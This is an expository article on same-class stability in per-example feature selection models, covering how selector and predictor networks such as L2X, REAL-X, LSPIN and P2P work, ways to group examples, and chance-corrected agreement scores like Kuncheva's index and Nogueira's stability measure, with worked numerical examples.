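# Same-Class Stability of Selected Features: Measuring It, Training for It, and Testing What It Proves

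## Models that choose features for each example, and what stable means

Some machine-learning models select, separately for each example, a few input features to base the prediction on. Such a model has same-class stability if it selects the same or nearly the same features for examples of one class, such as images of the digit 3 or cells of one type. Some researchers treat this agreement as a sign that an explanation is worth having, and some train models for it directly. Two other properties are also called stability, and a model can have one of the three without the others.

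### One list for everyone, or one per example

A feature is one measured quantity of an example. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, has 784 features, which are the brightness values of the pixels in a 28-by-28 grid. A cell in a gene-expression study has thousands, one per gene, each measuring how active that gene is. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) uses blood cells with 2,000 genes each, and another gene dataset with 5,748 features and only 136 training examples. With so many more features than examples, a flexible model can easily find a combination of genes that fits the training examples by chance, which is one reason to discard most of the features.

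Global feature selection keeps the same features for every example and discards the rest. From p features, it seeks a subset of at most k on which a chosen model predicts best. There are usually too many subsets to try, so practical methods take shortcuts. The F-test scores each feature separately, comparing the differences between its class averages with its variation within classes. Search methods add or drop features one at a time. The field is mature, and *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 71 real tabular datasets. Neural networks can also select features globally. *GRAFT* (2026), a model that predicts survival times, learns one switch per feature and applies the same switches to every patient.

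A single list of features works badly when different examples depend on different features. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with ten artificial examples from two groups. In one group the outcome is y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃, in the other it is y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅, and the model does not receive the group labels. A global list has to keep all five features, although no example needs more than three. A linear model on that list must also use one coefficient for x₁ across all examples, although the correct value is −2 in one group and 0 in the other. *Context-Aware Feature Selection and Classification* (2023) gives the example of a loan officer, who may decide one application on income and credit score and the next on the number of missed payments.

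Selection per example, which the literature calls instance-wise feature selection, gives each example its own list. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, state the goal formally: for an example x with class y, find the smallest set S of features such that

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x),

where x_S is the part of x that lies in S. For a digit, that means the smallest handful of pixels that leaves the probabilities of the ten digits where the whole image put them. The saving can be large. In one of their MNIST experiments Yang and colleagues report a median of 8 selected pixels per image, while all the images together drew on 165 different pixels.

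### The selector and the predictor

Most models of this kind have two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. Given an image of a 3, for example, the selector reads all 784 brightness values and outputs one number per pixel. Those numbers determine the mask, a vector with a one for each selected pixel and a zero for every other pixel. The model multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, which sets everything outside the selection to zero. The predictor takes the result and outputs a probability for each digit. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions accurate while keeping the number of selected pixels small.

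Note that the selector sees the whole image. Only the predictor has to make do with the selected pixels.

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. The mask makes this difficult because it switches each feature either on or off, and such a switch does not respond to tiny changes. Much of the difference between the models is in how they get around this problem.

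*Learning to Explain* (L2X; Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaces the hard choice of features with a smooth random approximation during training. The user sets one number of features, k, for all examples in advance. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary from one example to the next. It trains the selector with a reinforcement learning method and uses a third, "baseline" network.

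REAL-X (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) changes the order of training so that the predictor first learns from randomly masked inputs, and the selector then learns which features to pick for it. This order is meant to prevent label encoding, in which the mask's pattern alone reveals the class. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an L2X model that reached 96% accuracy on MNIST while selecting a single pixel.

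The Locally Sparse Interpretable Network (LSPIN), which Yang and colleagues also posted in 2021, trains its selector and predictor together. The selector sets a gate, a learned switch between 0 and 1, for each feature. The training loss can include a penalty for giving similar examples different gates.

Recent papers still use the two-part design. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) uses LSPIN-style gates in a different kind of network. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) keep the selector and predictor but blend each feature with a random replacement value instead of setting it to zero. On their synthetic data, a typical run took five seconds, compared with an hour and nineteen minutes for INVASE.

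### Built in, or added afterwards

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) distinguishes models with built-in explanations from methods that explain a finished model, such as the widely used LIME and SHAP. LIME alters an input in many small ways, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average when it is added to different combinations of the others. Both methods estimate what a separate computation depends on, and the estimate can be wrong. With built-in selection, the predictor never receives the features outside the mask.

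Some methods are hard to classify as either built-in selection or after-the-fact explanation. Chen and colleagues designed L2X to explain a finished model and fitted it to that model's outputs, but later comparisons fit it to the true labels, which makes it a classifier with built-in selection. Yang and colleagues describe INVASE as imitating a baseline model that uses all the features, whereas Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoGate*, class it as built-in selection and put only REAL-X among the after-the-fact methods. Jiang and colleagues seem to be right about INVASE, because its baseline network, according to Jethani and colleagues, reduces the noise in the gradients without changing the objective of the selector and predictor.

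The distinction determines what a stability penalty can damage. Training a built-in selector to produce steadier masks changes the predictor's inputs, which may lower accuracy. Training a separate explainer to do the same leaves the finished model's predictions unchanged, but the explanations may become less faithful to what the model does.

### Three properties with one name

Same-class stability compares the masks of different examples that share a class, within one trained model. The examples may look quite unlike each other.

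Neighbour stability compares inputs that lie close together, whatever their classes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "stability" in this sense. When the input changes slightly, they require the explanation to change by at most some multiple of that amount, and they let the multiple vary between regions of the data.

Retraining stability compares the features selected in separate training runs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, define it as robustness to the sampling of the data and to the algorithm's own randomness. The usual test is to draw many random resamples of the dataset, run the selection on each and measure how much the chosen features vary; Schäfer and colleagues used 25 resamples. That literature mostly concerns global lists. For a per-example selector, the natural counterpart is to compare the masks that different runs give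 the same cell or image.

A made-up case with four genes shows how far these can come apart. Genes 1 and 2 always have equal activity, and so do genes 3 and 4. A cell is of type A if gene 1 is more active than gene 3, and otherwise of type B. Someone trains a model twice, with different random seeds, and gets these masks:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Every type A cell | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
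| Every type B cell | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

Within either run, same-class stability is perfect. Neighbour stability fails at the border between the types: a cell with activities (5.1, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0) and one with (5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1) are almost identical, yet they have no selected gene in common. Retraining stability is absent altogether, since no cell keeps its gene from one run to the next. Accuracy would reveal none of this, because the paired genes are interchangeable. (The predictor could also name the type from the position of the one in the mask, without looking at any gene's activity.)

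Conversely, a selector can choose similar pixels for neighbouring images but different pixels across the class as a whole. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without. A selector could shift its pixels only gradually as the strokes shift, yet select the crossbar for one style and the upper corner for the other.

A global list gives every example the same mask, so it has perfect same-class and neighbour stability by construction. The list may still be unreliable, since the search-based methods in the comparison by Schäfer and colleagues ranked near the bottom for retraining stability.

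The LSPIN paper uses "stable" in two of these senses. Yang and colleagues define stability as consistency between the explanations of similar samples, and they measure it on nearby images. But in the captions to their pictures of digits, they write that a stronger penalty makes the selection "more stable across samples within a class". A good score on nearby images does not establish this second claim. Jiang and colleagues make the related complaint that LSPIN selects similar features for similar samples but does not guarantee that samples of one class will cluster together after selection.

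### What else a selection should be

Stability is cheap if nothing else counts, so researchers report it next to other qualities.

Sparsity describes how few features the mask lets through. A low median can hide exceptions. In Yang and colleagues' main results on the blood-cell data, which has 2,000 genes, the median selection was below 20 genes, but they also report that the model selected more than 200 genes for 8.6% of the training cells. They take this as a sign that the model may be overfitting on those cells.

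Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. The common test is to remove features and check whether the prediction worsens most when the ones marked as important are removed. A faithful explanation can still contain irrelevant features. If a model relies on a column of pure noise, a mask that includes that column is faithful even though the selection is bad. Schäfer and colleagues therefore test separately for what they call validity, by adding noise columns to a dataset and counting how many of the selected features are original ones.

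Between-class diversity measures how much masks differ between classes. It guards against using one mask for every example, which would score perfectly on same-class stability. Low diversity is not always a fault, though. When Ellinson and colleagues ran their model on breast tumours of four molecular subtypes, the gene ESR1 had an average mask value of 0.999 over 100 test tumours, so the model selected it for practically every tumour. One gene can help separate several classes through its value, without any change in the mask.

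### Why ask for agreement within a class

One benefit of stable selection is that it makes the model easier to understand. If the model selects roughly the same pixels for every 3, a reader can learn a single account of how it recognises a 3, then study the images that depart from it. With different pixels for each 3, the reader has a separate explanation for every image, and it is hard to say what they have learned about the class.

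Stable selection leaves a laboratory with fewer genes to follow up. If a model selects ten genes for each of 100 cells of one type, the total is ten genes when every cell gets the same ones and a thousand when no two cells share any. Biologists already use single genes as markers for some cell types, such as ITGAM for microglia, the immune cells of the brain, and PDGFRA for the precursors of oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres. A model that selected one such gene per cell type would produce results that a laboratory could use.

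A short list of genes is worth the cost of experiments only if repeating the selection would produce a similar list, so the laboratory also needs retraining stability. Nogueira and colleagues note that biomedical researchers treat this stability as a proxy for reproducibility, because a gene that drops out when the sample changes slightly is more likely to be an accident of the data than a clinical signal. Changing the method can matter as much as changing the sample. On the same breast-cancer data, the top ten genes from *Hide&Seek* and the top ten from L2X had one gene in common, while *Hide&Seek* and REAL-X shared five.

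Too much agreement may also be undesirable, because the reason to select features for each example is that members of one class may differ. The plain-language summary of *Hide&Seek* gives the example of one patient whose diagnosis depends on diet and exercise and another for whom genetics is decisive. Yang and colleagues found similar differences when they predicted breast cancer survival. Their model selected age and tumour size for 57.2% of the patients, and only a ratio computed from the lymph nodes for 1.2%. Training the model to select the same features for all these patients would make the explanations more uniform, but if the small group is real, it would also hide how those patients differ from the rest.

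## Deciding which examples should share features

Measuring whether similar examples get the same features requires first deciding which examples count as similar. In its catalogue of explanation metrics, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats this decision as the main difference between measures of this kind. Some compare each input with its close neighbours, others with inputs that have the same predicted label.

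### Four ways to pair examples

The most direct option is to pair examples with the same true label, for instance all images that people labelled as a 7. This suits a biologist who wants one list of genes per cell type. It requires labels, and it makes sense only if the same features are relevant to all members of a class. The model's mistakes are also a problem. If it classifies a 7 as a 1, there is little reason to expect its mask for that image to resemble its masks for the 7s it classifies correctly.

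Pairing by predicted label puts that misread 7 with the 1s. This works on unlabelled data, and it suits the question of why the model gave a certain answer, provided that the model reaches each answer in only one way. The two groupings differ only on examples the model misclassifies, which for LSPIN were about 2% of the MNIST test images.

A third option ignores labels and pairs inputs that lie within a fixed distance of each other. The distance metric has to reflect the similarities that matter, and the radius has to suit the data. A radius that is too small leaves unusual examples without partners, and one that is too large pairs examples from different classes. Some measures instead use a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which guarantees every example a partner, though possibly a distant one.

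A kernel replaces the cutoff with a weight. A common choice is the Gaussian or radial basis function kernel,

K = exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between two examples and h is a width that the user sets. With h = 1, a pair at distance 1 has weight 0.61, a pair at distance 2 has 0.14 and a pair at distance 3 has 0.01. LSPIN's stability penalty uses a kernel of the user's choosing. It need not depend on distance at all: a kernel that is 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise reproduces the grouping by label, and multiplying it by the Gaussian kernel keeps only the pairs that are both close and of one class.

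Some pairs of digits show where the groupings part company:

| Pair of images | Same true label | Same predicted label | Within a small distance | Gaussian kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without, both read correctly | yes | yes | probably not | small |
| A 4 with an almost closed top and a similar 9, both read correctly | no | no | yes | large |
| The same 4, misread as a 9, and the similar 9 | no | yes | yes | large |
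| A 7 and an exact copy, moved three pixels to the right | yes | yes, if both read correctly | probably not | small |

Selecting the same features for the 4 and the 9 would be reasonable if the model uses the gap at the top, because the same few pixels, dark in the 4 and bright in the 9, would identify both digits. But a model may recognise most 9s by another part of the digit, and then its masks have to change somewhere between the two shapes. Grouping examples by distance counts that change as instability, while grouping by true label leaves the pair out of the comparison.

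### Honegger's stability axiom

An early formal version of the predicted-label grouping comes from a master's thesis. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed three axioms for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which give each feature of an example an importance score. Identical inputs must have identical explanations (identity), different inputs must have different explanations (separability), and similar inputs must have similar explanations (stability). For classification, the stability axiom becomes

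p(x_a) = p(x_b) ⇒ c(e_a) = c(e_b),

where p(x) is the predicted class of an input x, e is its explanation, and c(e) is the cluster that contains the explanation. In words, examples with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster.

To test this, Honegger uses an algorithm to group all the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes. For each class, Honegger then compares the set of examples the model assigns to that class with the set whose explanations are in the matching cluster. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. If a model predicts a certain machine failure ten times, and the matching cluster contains nine of those ten explanations and nothing else, the score is 0.9.

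This score compares sets of examples, not sets of features, so two explanations can share a cluster even if their most important features differ, as long as the explanations of other classes are further away.

Honegger tried the axiom on a year of hourly records from 100 machines, about 873,000 rows in all. Each row had 19 features, such as vibration and recent error codes, and the classes were "no failure" and the failure of one of four components. LIME and SHAP explained the predictions of two models, a set of boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Honegger reports these similarities, rounded here to two decimals:

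| Predicted class | Trees, k-means: LIME / SHAP | Network, k-means: LIME / SHAP | Network, hierarchical: LIME / SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Component 1 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.97 |
| Component 2 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Component 3 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 |
| Component 4 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |

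Honegger concluded that SHAP is more consistent than LIME. For the trees, a single overall count would have supported the opposite conclusion, because LIME broke the axiom for 164 of 218,115 examples and SHAP for 316. Rows without a failure outnumber each type of failure by hundreds to one, so they dominate any overall count. This is a good reason to report agreement separately for each class.

The scores also depend heavily on the clustering. For component 3, LIME's score on the network fell from 0.94 to 0.53 when Honegger switched from k-means to hierarchical clustering, although the explanations were the same. An earlier attempt with another version of hierarchical clustering had put almost everything into one cluster and left four explanations on their own. The k-means runs started from the average explanation of each class, which helps the clusters match the classes. SHAP took over five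 minutes per explanation on the network, so that comparison used only 5,456 examples, probably with a few dozen at most of each type of failure.

The choice between predicted and true labels matters here too. The trees labelled 6% of the actual failures of component 1 as "no failure". Under the axiom, the explanations for these cases should resemble those for healthy machines. That is sensible for an engineer asking why there was no alarm, but someone looking for warning signs of the failure would want to compare these cases with the other failures of component 1.

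Regression has no classes, so Honegger went back to distances. For each house in a dataset of sales around Seattle, the test ranks the other houses by their similarity to it, ranks them again by how similar their explanations are to its explanation, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. The median over 5,355 houses was 0.72 for SHAP and 0.50 for LIME. The thesis therefore uses "stability" to mean agreement within a predicted class for classification, but agreement that decreases with distance for regression.

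*Interpretability in healthcare* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2021) later applied identity, separability and stability to health data, and added other measures such as users' trust. It compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found that the best one depended on the measure. MAPLE did best on identity and Anchors on trust, while LIME was worst on identity but best on separability. But on Honegger's machine data, LIME did worse than SHAP on separability when explaining the trees, with about 22,000 duplicate explanations against 312, so a ranking from one dataset is weak evidence about another.

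LIME samples altered inputs at random, so it can explain the same image in two ways and scores poorly on identity. This also affects comparisons within a class, since some of the disagreement between its explanations of two images of a 3 may be sampling noise. After training, LSPIN removes the random noise from its gates before making predictions, so any difference between two of its masks comes from the inputs.

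### Classes with more than one kind of member

The main objection to comparing whole classes is that a class may contain subtypes that need different features, in which case correct masks will differ.

Suppose such a class, A, has 100 examples, half of which need features 1 and 2 and half of which need features 3 and 4. Class B has 100 examples that all need features 4 and 5, and the model always selects exactly the right features. In the cluster test, the hierarchical method that Honegger settled on would merge the second half of class A with class B, since they share feature 4. Class A would then score 50/100 = 0.5 and class B 100/150 = 0.67, although no mask is wrong. With k-means started from the class averages, both classes would score a perfect 1, so the scores would not reveal that the two halves of class A have no feature in common.

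Yang and colleagues built this kind of variety into their artificial data. In their two-group regression, the correct masks for the two groups use five features between them but share only feature 3, so they would agree poorly if both groups counted as one class. The linear version of LSPIN recovered the right features for each group from ten training examples. With six, it missed one feature in the second group.

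In a variant of this task, feature 3 lowers the outcome in one group and raises it in the other. LSPIN again found exactly the right features. Both groups' masks include feature 3, but they don't show that its effects are opposite, because a mask shows only which features the model used, not whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

One of their classification tasks, with 11 features, is closer to the usual setting. If feature 11 is negative, the class depends on the product of features 1 and 2, and otherwise on the squares of features 3 to 6. Each class contains examples of both kinds, so the correct masks for two members of a class may share only feature 11. LSPIN scored 0.976 on a measure that equals 1 when the selected features are exactly the relevant ones. Requiring the same mask for the whole class would have penalized LSPIN.

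Real data rarely come with a list of the correct features. The breast cancer dataset covers 538,315 patients, so the 1.2% for whom LSPIN selected only the lymph-node ratio would be more than 6,000 people. That is too many to dismiss as outliers, but the group's size doesn't show that it is medically real. The model may have found patients whose survival depends mainly on their lymph nodes, or it may have used one of several equally good ways to predict the same outcome. Finding the group again after retraining would make the first explanation more plausible.

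Yang and colleagues left the stability penalty off in all of these experiments, so training did not push similar examples toward similar masks. The results show that the selector can find different features for different groups, but they don't show whether it would still do so with the penalty on.

### Comparing within subtypes or neighbourhoods

The natural reply to this objection is to require agreement only within smaller groups. Meng, Liu and colleagues call explanations at this level "cohort explanations", which fall between a single explanation of the whole model and a separate one for each example.

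*Building trust in deep learning-based immune response predictors with interpretable explanations* provides an example using a model that predicts which peptides, short chains of amino acids, bind to a particular immune molecule. The researchers sorted the peptides into ten clusters by sequence, took 100 binding peptides from each, and compared the distances between explanations within a cluster with the distances between clusters. All these peptides belong to the same class, but under this test, only those with similar sequences should have closely matching explanations.

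Others combine class and distance without forming subtypes. *Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations* compares each example's explanation with that of its nearest neighbor with the same predicted label. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, uses a graph in which patients with more similar features have stronger connections. It measures stability among strongly connected patients, which is similar to weighting them with a kernel.

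This reply works well in the two-group regression. The groups centre on opposite values of all five features. Based on the distributions that Yang and colleagues give, the typical distance between two examples is about 2.2 within a group and 5 across groups, so a radius between these values would mostly pair examples that need the same features. The reply works less well in the task with 11 features. Two examples can be identical except that feature 11 is −0.01 in one and 0.01 in the other. These close neighbours need different masks, so a correct model will select different features for them.

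Distance is also less reliable when there are many features. Suppose two subtypes of cell differ in five genes out of 2,000. An ordinary distance adds up the differences in all 2,000, so random variation in the other 1,995 can outweigh the differences in those five. The selector would then have to treat cells alike because they are similar in features it is supposed to discard. Known subtypes are a better basis where they exist, and so is a distance computed on genes that biologists already consider relevant.

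Smaller groups can also mislead if someone defines the subtypes by looking at the masks. Any model will then seem stable, because putting each distinct mask in its own group gives perfect agreement. The peptide study avoids this by clustering the sequences rather than the explanations. It also seems wise to report agreement both for the whole class and within subtypes. If it is much higher within subtypes, the class probably contains several kinds of example, and the reader can look at how they differ.

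### Pixels or regions

Comparing selected features across examples also requires defining what counts as the same feature. In a gene dataset, column 17 is the same gene in every cell, so the definition is clear, although strongly correlated genes can substitute for each other. In images, pixel 17 is only a position, and it may show part of the object in one picture and background in the next.

Even a small shift can make equivalent selections look unrelated. Suppose a vertical stroke is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with brightness 1 on a background of 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the two images have no bright pixel in common, so a selector that picks the top, middle and bottom of the stroke in both images scores zero for agreement. Euclidean distance doesn't reveal the similarity either. The two images are √40 (about 6.3) apart, but each is only √20 (about 4.5) from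 an empty image.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, select whole regions of an image instead. Their method, P2P, first uses a standard algorithm to divide the image into about 100 small regions that follow its visible structure. The selector computes a value for every pixel, and P2P bases each region's probability of selection on the average value of its pixels. P2P then keeps or blacks out each region, and the predictor classifies what remains. The amount kept varies from image to image because P2P first limits the selection to a small share of the image, then raises the limit in steps until the predictor gives some class a high enough probability (0.99 on most of the datasets).

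A mask made of single pixels can support accurate predictions and still be useless as an explanation. Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained a classifier on images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an evenly spaced grid that left only 20% of the pixels visible. It reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for whole images. The grid has perfect same-class stability but doesn't show what makes a picture a dog or a ship.

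P2P reached 94.5% accuracy on the same dataset. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for whole images, so selecting regions can lose some accuracy. P2P's selections fall on the object more often than those of earlier methods. On photographs of ten everyday categories such as clocks, dogs and trains, 47% of the area P2P selected was on the object, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for a random selection.

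Regions are easier for a person to compare than scattered pixels, but a program cannot yet compare them directly because P2P divides every image differently. The seventeenth region of one clock picture has no counterpart in another. Vandenhirtz and Vogt test accuracy, faithfulness and how well the selection falls on the object, but not agreement within a class. Measuring that would require matching the regions first, for example by naming the part of the object each one shows. Each clock picture would then have a list of selected parts, such as the hands and the rim, and one could compare these lists like lists of genes. Naming errors would show up as disagreement between masks. Two clock pictures may also have lists of different lengths, even if the model relies on the hands in both, because P2P keeps more of the image in difficult cases.

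## Scoring how far the selections agree

Suppose a dataset has ten genes, and a trained model selects three of them for each of four cells of one type. Listing only the selected genes, the masks are

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {1, 2, 4}, C = {1, 2, 3}, D = {1, 5, 6}.

All four masks contain gene 1, which is the only gene D shares with the others. The other three also contain gene 2. Several measures can score this agreement, and they differ mostly in how much they correct for chance.

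### Overlap between pairs

The Jaccard similarity, which Honegger applied to sets of examples, also works for sets of features. For two masks it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A and B share genes 1 and 2 and together cover genes 1 to 4, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The score for a class is the average over all pairs of its masks. Four masks make six pairs:

| Pair | Shared genes | Genes in either mask | Jaccard | Kuncheva's index |
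|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A and D | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| B and D | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| C and D | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| Average | 1.67 | | 0.433 | 0.365 |

The average Jaccard similarity of 0.433 is easy to explain, but it is hard to tell whether it is high because random masks overlap too. Two random masks of three genes out of ten have an average similarity of 0.20. With eight genes out of ten, the average is 0.67, so a model can raise its score just by selecting more genes.

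An agreement score that also counts the features neither mask selects is worse for sparse masks. Two 8-pixel masks with no pixels in common still agree on 768 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, for a score of 0.98.

### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), proposed a correction for comparing repeated runs of a search method. If two masks each select k features out of n and share r of them, the index is

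I = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

The term k²/n is the expected overlap between two random masks, since each of the k features in one has a k/n probability of being in the other. The index is 1 for identical masks, close to 0 for random ones and negative for masks that overlap less than expected by chance.

Two random selections of three genes out of ten would share 9/10 = 0.9 genes on average. A and B share two genes, so their index is (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.524. A and D share one, so their index is 0.1/2.1 = 0.048, barely better than chance. The average index over the six pairs is 0.365.

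This correction depends on n, and the right value of n is not always obvious. If the dataset contained only the six genes that appear in some mask, chance would produce an overlap of 1.5 and the average index would fall to 0.11. If it contained 2,000 genes, the index would rise to 0.55. The masks are the same in all three cases, so anyone can raise the score by adding columns that no sensible model would select.

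The same problem arises with MNIST. Two random masks of 8 pixels drawn from the whole image share 64/784 = 0.08 pixels on average. But in the experiment where LSPIN selected a median of 8 pixels per image, it used only 165 different pixels, and two random masks drawn from that pool share 64/165 = 0.39 on average. For a pair with one pixel in common, the index is 0.12 with the larger pool and 0.08 with the smaller. The choice of pool matters less for pairs that agree well. With four pixels in common, the values are 0.49 and 0.47.

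Both pools have flaws. The full image includes pixels near the edge that are black in almost every picture. The 165 pixels depend on the model under test, so a selector that correctly excludes most of the image would be held to a higher standard than one that selects pixels from all over it. A reasonable compromise is to count the pixels that vary appreciably in the training data, fix that list before looking at any masks, and use it for every model in the comparison.

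### Masks of different sizes

Kuncheva's index requires masks of equal size. That suits L2X, where the user fixes the number of features, but not LSPIN, where the number varies between samples. Yang and colleagues report that on MNIST, LSPIN selected fewer than 5 pixels for 5.9% of images, 5 to 9 for 79.4%, and 10 or more for the rest.

Nogueira and colleagues reviewed 15 measures from the literature and found that none had all of the five properties they considered necessary:

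1. The measure has a value for any collection of feature sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls whenever the selection of the individual features becomes more variable.
3. Its upper and lower limits do not depend on how many features there are or how many the method selects.
4. It reaches its maximum if all the sets are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value for random selections is constant.

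Jaccard similarity fails only the fifth requirement, and Kuncheva's index fails only the first. The fourth needs stating because some published measures violate it. Two gave a perfect score when half the sets contained a feature that the other half lacked, and another gave perfectly consistent selections different scores depending on their size.

Their own measure has all five properties. It starts from the features rather than from pairs of masks. Let M be the number of masks, d the number of features, k̄ the average mask size and p_f the share of masks that contain feature f. The variance of each feature's selection is

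s_f² = M/(M − 1) · p_f (1 − p_f),

and the stability estimate is

Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ s_f²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)].

The numerator is the average variance across features, and the denominator is the average variance that random masks would have. In the example:

| Gene | Share of masks | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 0.333 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1/4 each | 0.250 each |
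| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

The variances add up to 1.333, so their average over the ten genes is 0.133. The average mask contains 3 of the 10 genes, so the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The result is 1 − 0.133/0.21 = 0.365, the same as the average of Kuncheva's index. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the two measures are always equal when every mask has the same size. They are equal because the average overlap between pairs of masks is k̄ minus the sum of the variances. Here that is 3 − 1.333 = 1.67, as in the table of pairs.

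Working from features is also faster. A class with 1,000 test images has 499,500 pairs of masks, but the formula needs only the mask sizes and a count of how often the model selected each pixel. *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, a web page by the same researchers, gives the calculation in four lines of Python. Python's usual numerical library leaves out the factor M/(M − 1) unless the user asks for it. This is an easy mistake to make, and it matters when there are few masks. The example would score 0.524 instead of 0.365.

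The measure also comes with a confidence interval. Write q for k̄/d, k_i for the size of mask i, and z_if for its entry for feature f, which is 1 if the mask contains the feature and 0 otherwise. Each mask gets a value

Φ_i = [(1/d) Σ z_if p_f − q k_i/d + (Φ/2)(2q k_i/d − k_i/d − q + 1)] / [q(1 − q)],

and the variance of the estimate is approximately

v = (4/M²) Σ (Φ_i − average Φ_i)².

The 95% interval is Φ ± 1.96√v. When all the masks have the same size, only the first term in the numerator of Φ_i varies, and it measures how popular the genes in that mask are. Adding up each mask's shares from the table gives 2.25 for A and C, 2 for B and 1.5 for D, which average 2. Dividing the differences from this average by 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 gives the differences in Φ_i, which are 0.119 for A and C, 0 for B and −0.238 for D. Their squares add up to 0.085, so v is 0.085 × 4/16 = 0.021, and the interval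 runs from about 0.08 to 0.65.

An interval this wide is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to quite a lot. It may even be too narrow, because the formula is an approximation for large numbers of masks. With 1,000 masks that vary to a similar degree, the interval would be about one-sixteenth as wide.

### From repeated training to different examples

Kuncheva and Nogueira et al. designed their measures for retraining stability, where each set of selected features comes from a separate training run. For same-class stability, each set is the mask of a different example, and all the masks come from one trained model. The measures are calculated the same way, but several of the conclusions change.

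The confidence interval reflects variation between examples, so it indicates how much the score might change with another set of test cells. Even a very narrow interval doesn't indicate how much the score might change if someone retrained the model.

The interval also assumes that the masks are independent. For a fixed model, this is reasonable if the examples are independent, but a gene dataset may contain hundreds of cells from each of a few patients. The effective number of observations is then closer to the number of patients, so it is safer to resample whole patients and recompute the score each time. To compare two models, Nogueira and colleagues provide a test that divides the difference between the two scores by √(v₁ + v₂), which assumes that the scores are independent. They are not independent if both models select features for the same test images, so it is better to resample the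 images and recompute the difference each time.

A low score is also weaker evidence that something is wrong. Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020) simulated bacterial data in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* and found that selection methods with lower scores on this measure picked more irrelevant features. Prediction error did not show this pattern. But in those simulations the same six features mattered in every dataset, so any disagreement had to involve a mistake. In a class with subtypes, half the members may need genes 1 to 3 and the other half genes 4 to 6. A perfect selector would then score only about 0.29 in a dataset of ten genes.

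For this reason, it would be a mistake to adopt the usual labels for these values. Nogueira and colleagues call a score below 0.40 poor and one above 0.75 excellent. They borrowed the scale from research on agreement between raters, such as doctors who sort the same patients into categories, because their measure is mathematically identical to Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic in that field. Here the masks correspond to the doctors and the features to the patients. Doctors who see the same patients ought to agree, but it is less clear that masks for different cells should select the same features.

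Finally, the correction for chance assumes that a random mask is equally likely to contain any feature, but real selectors pick some features more often than others. Suppose a selector picks 8 of 165 pixels per image, and half of its selections fall on the same 20 pixels. Two masks drawn independently at these rates would share about 0.9 pixels on average, compared with 0.39 if all pixels were equally likely. Part of the apparent agreement within a class may therefore come from pixels that the selector picks often for every class.

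### Comparing classes with each other

The remedy is to compute the same score for pairs of examples from different classes and report it next to the within-class score. Suppose four cells of a second type all have the mask {1, 7, 8}. Each shares only gene 1 with any cell of the first type, so the between-class Jaccard similarity is 0.2, against 0.433 within the first type. Two cells of the first type share 1.67 genes on average, and two cells of different types share 1. These counts can be computed without deciding how many genes belong in the pool. If a model gives every class the same mask, the within-class and between-class scores are equal.

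Shuffling the type labels gives a baseline that accounts for the selector picking some genes more often than others. Two cells of the same type share 2.33 genes on average, across both types. Repeatedly splitting the eight masks at random into two groups of four lowers that average to 1.57. This is still well above the 0.9 expected if every gene were equally likely to be selected, mostly because the selector picks gene 1 for every cell, so the fair comparison for 2.33 is 1.57.

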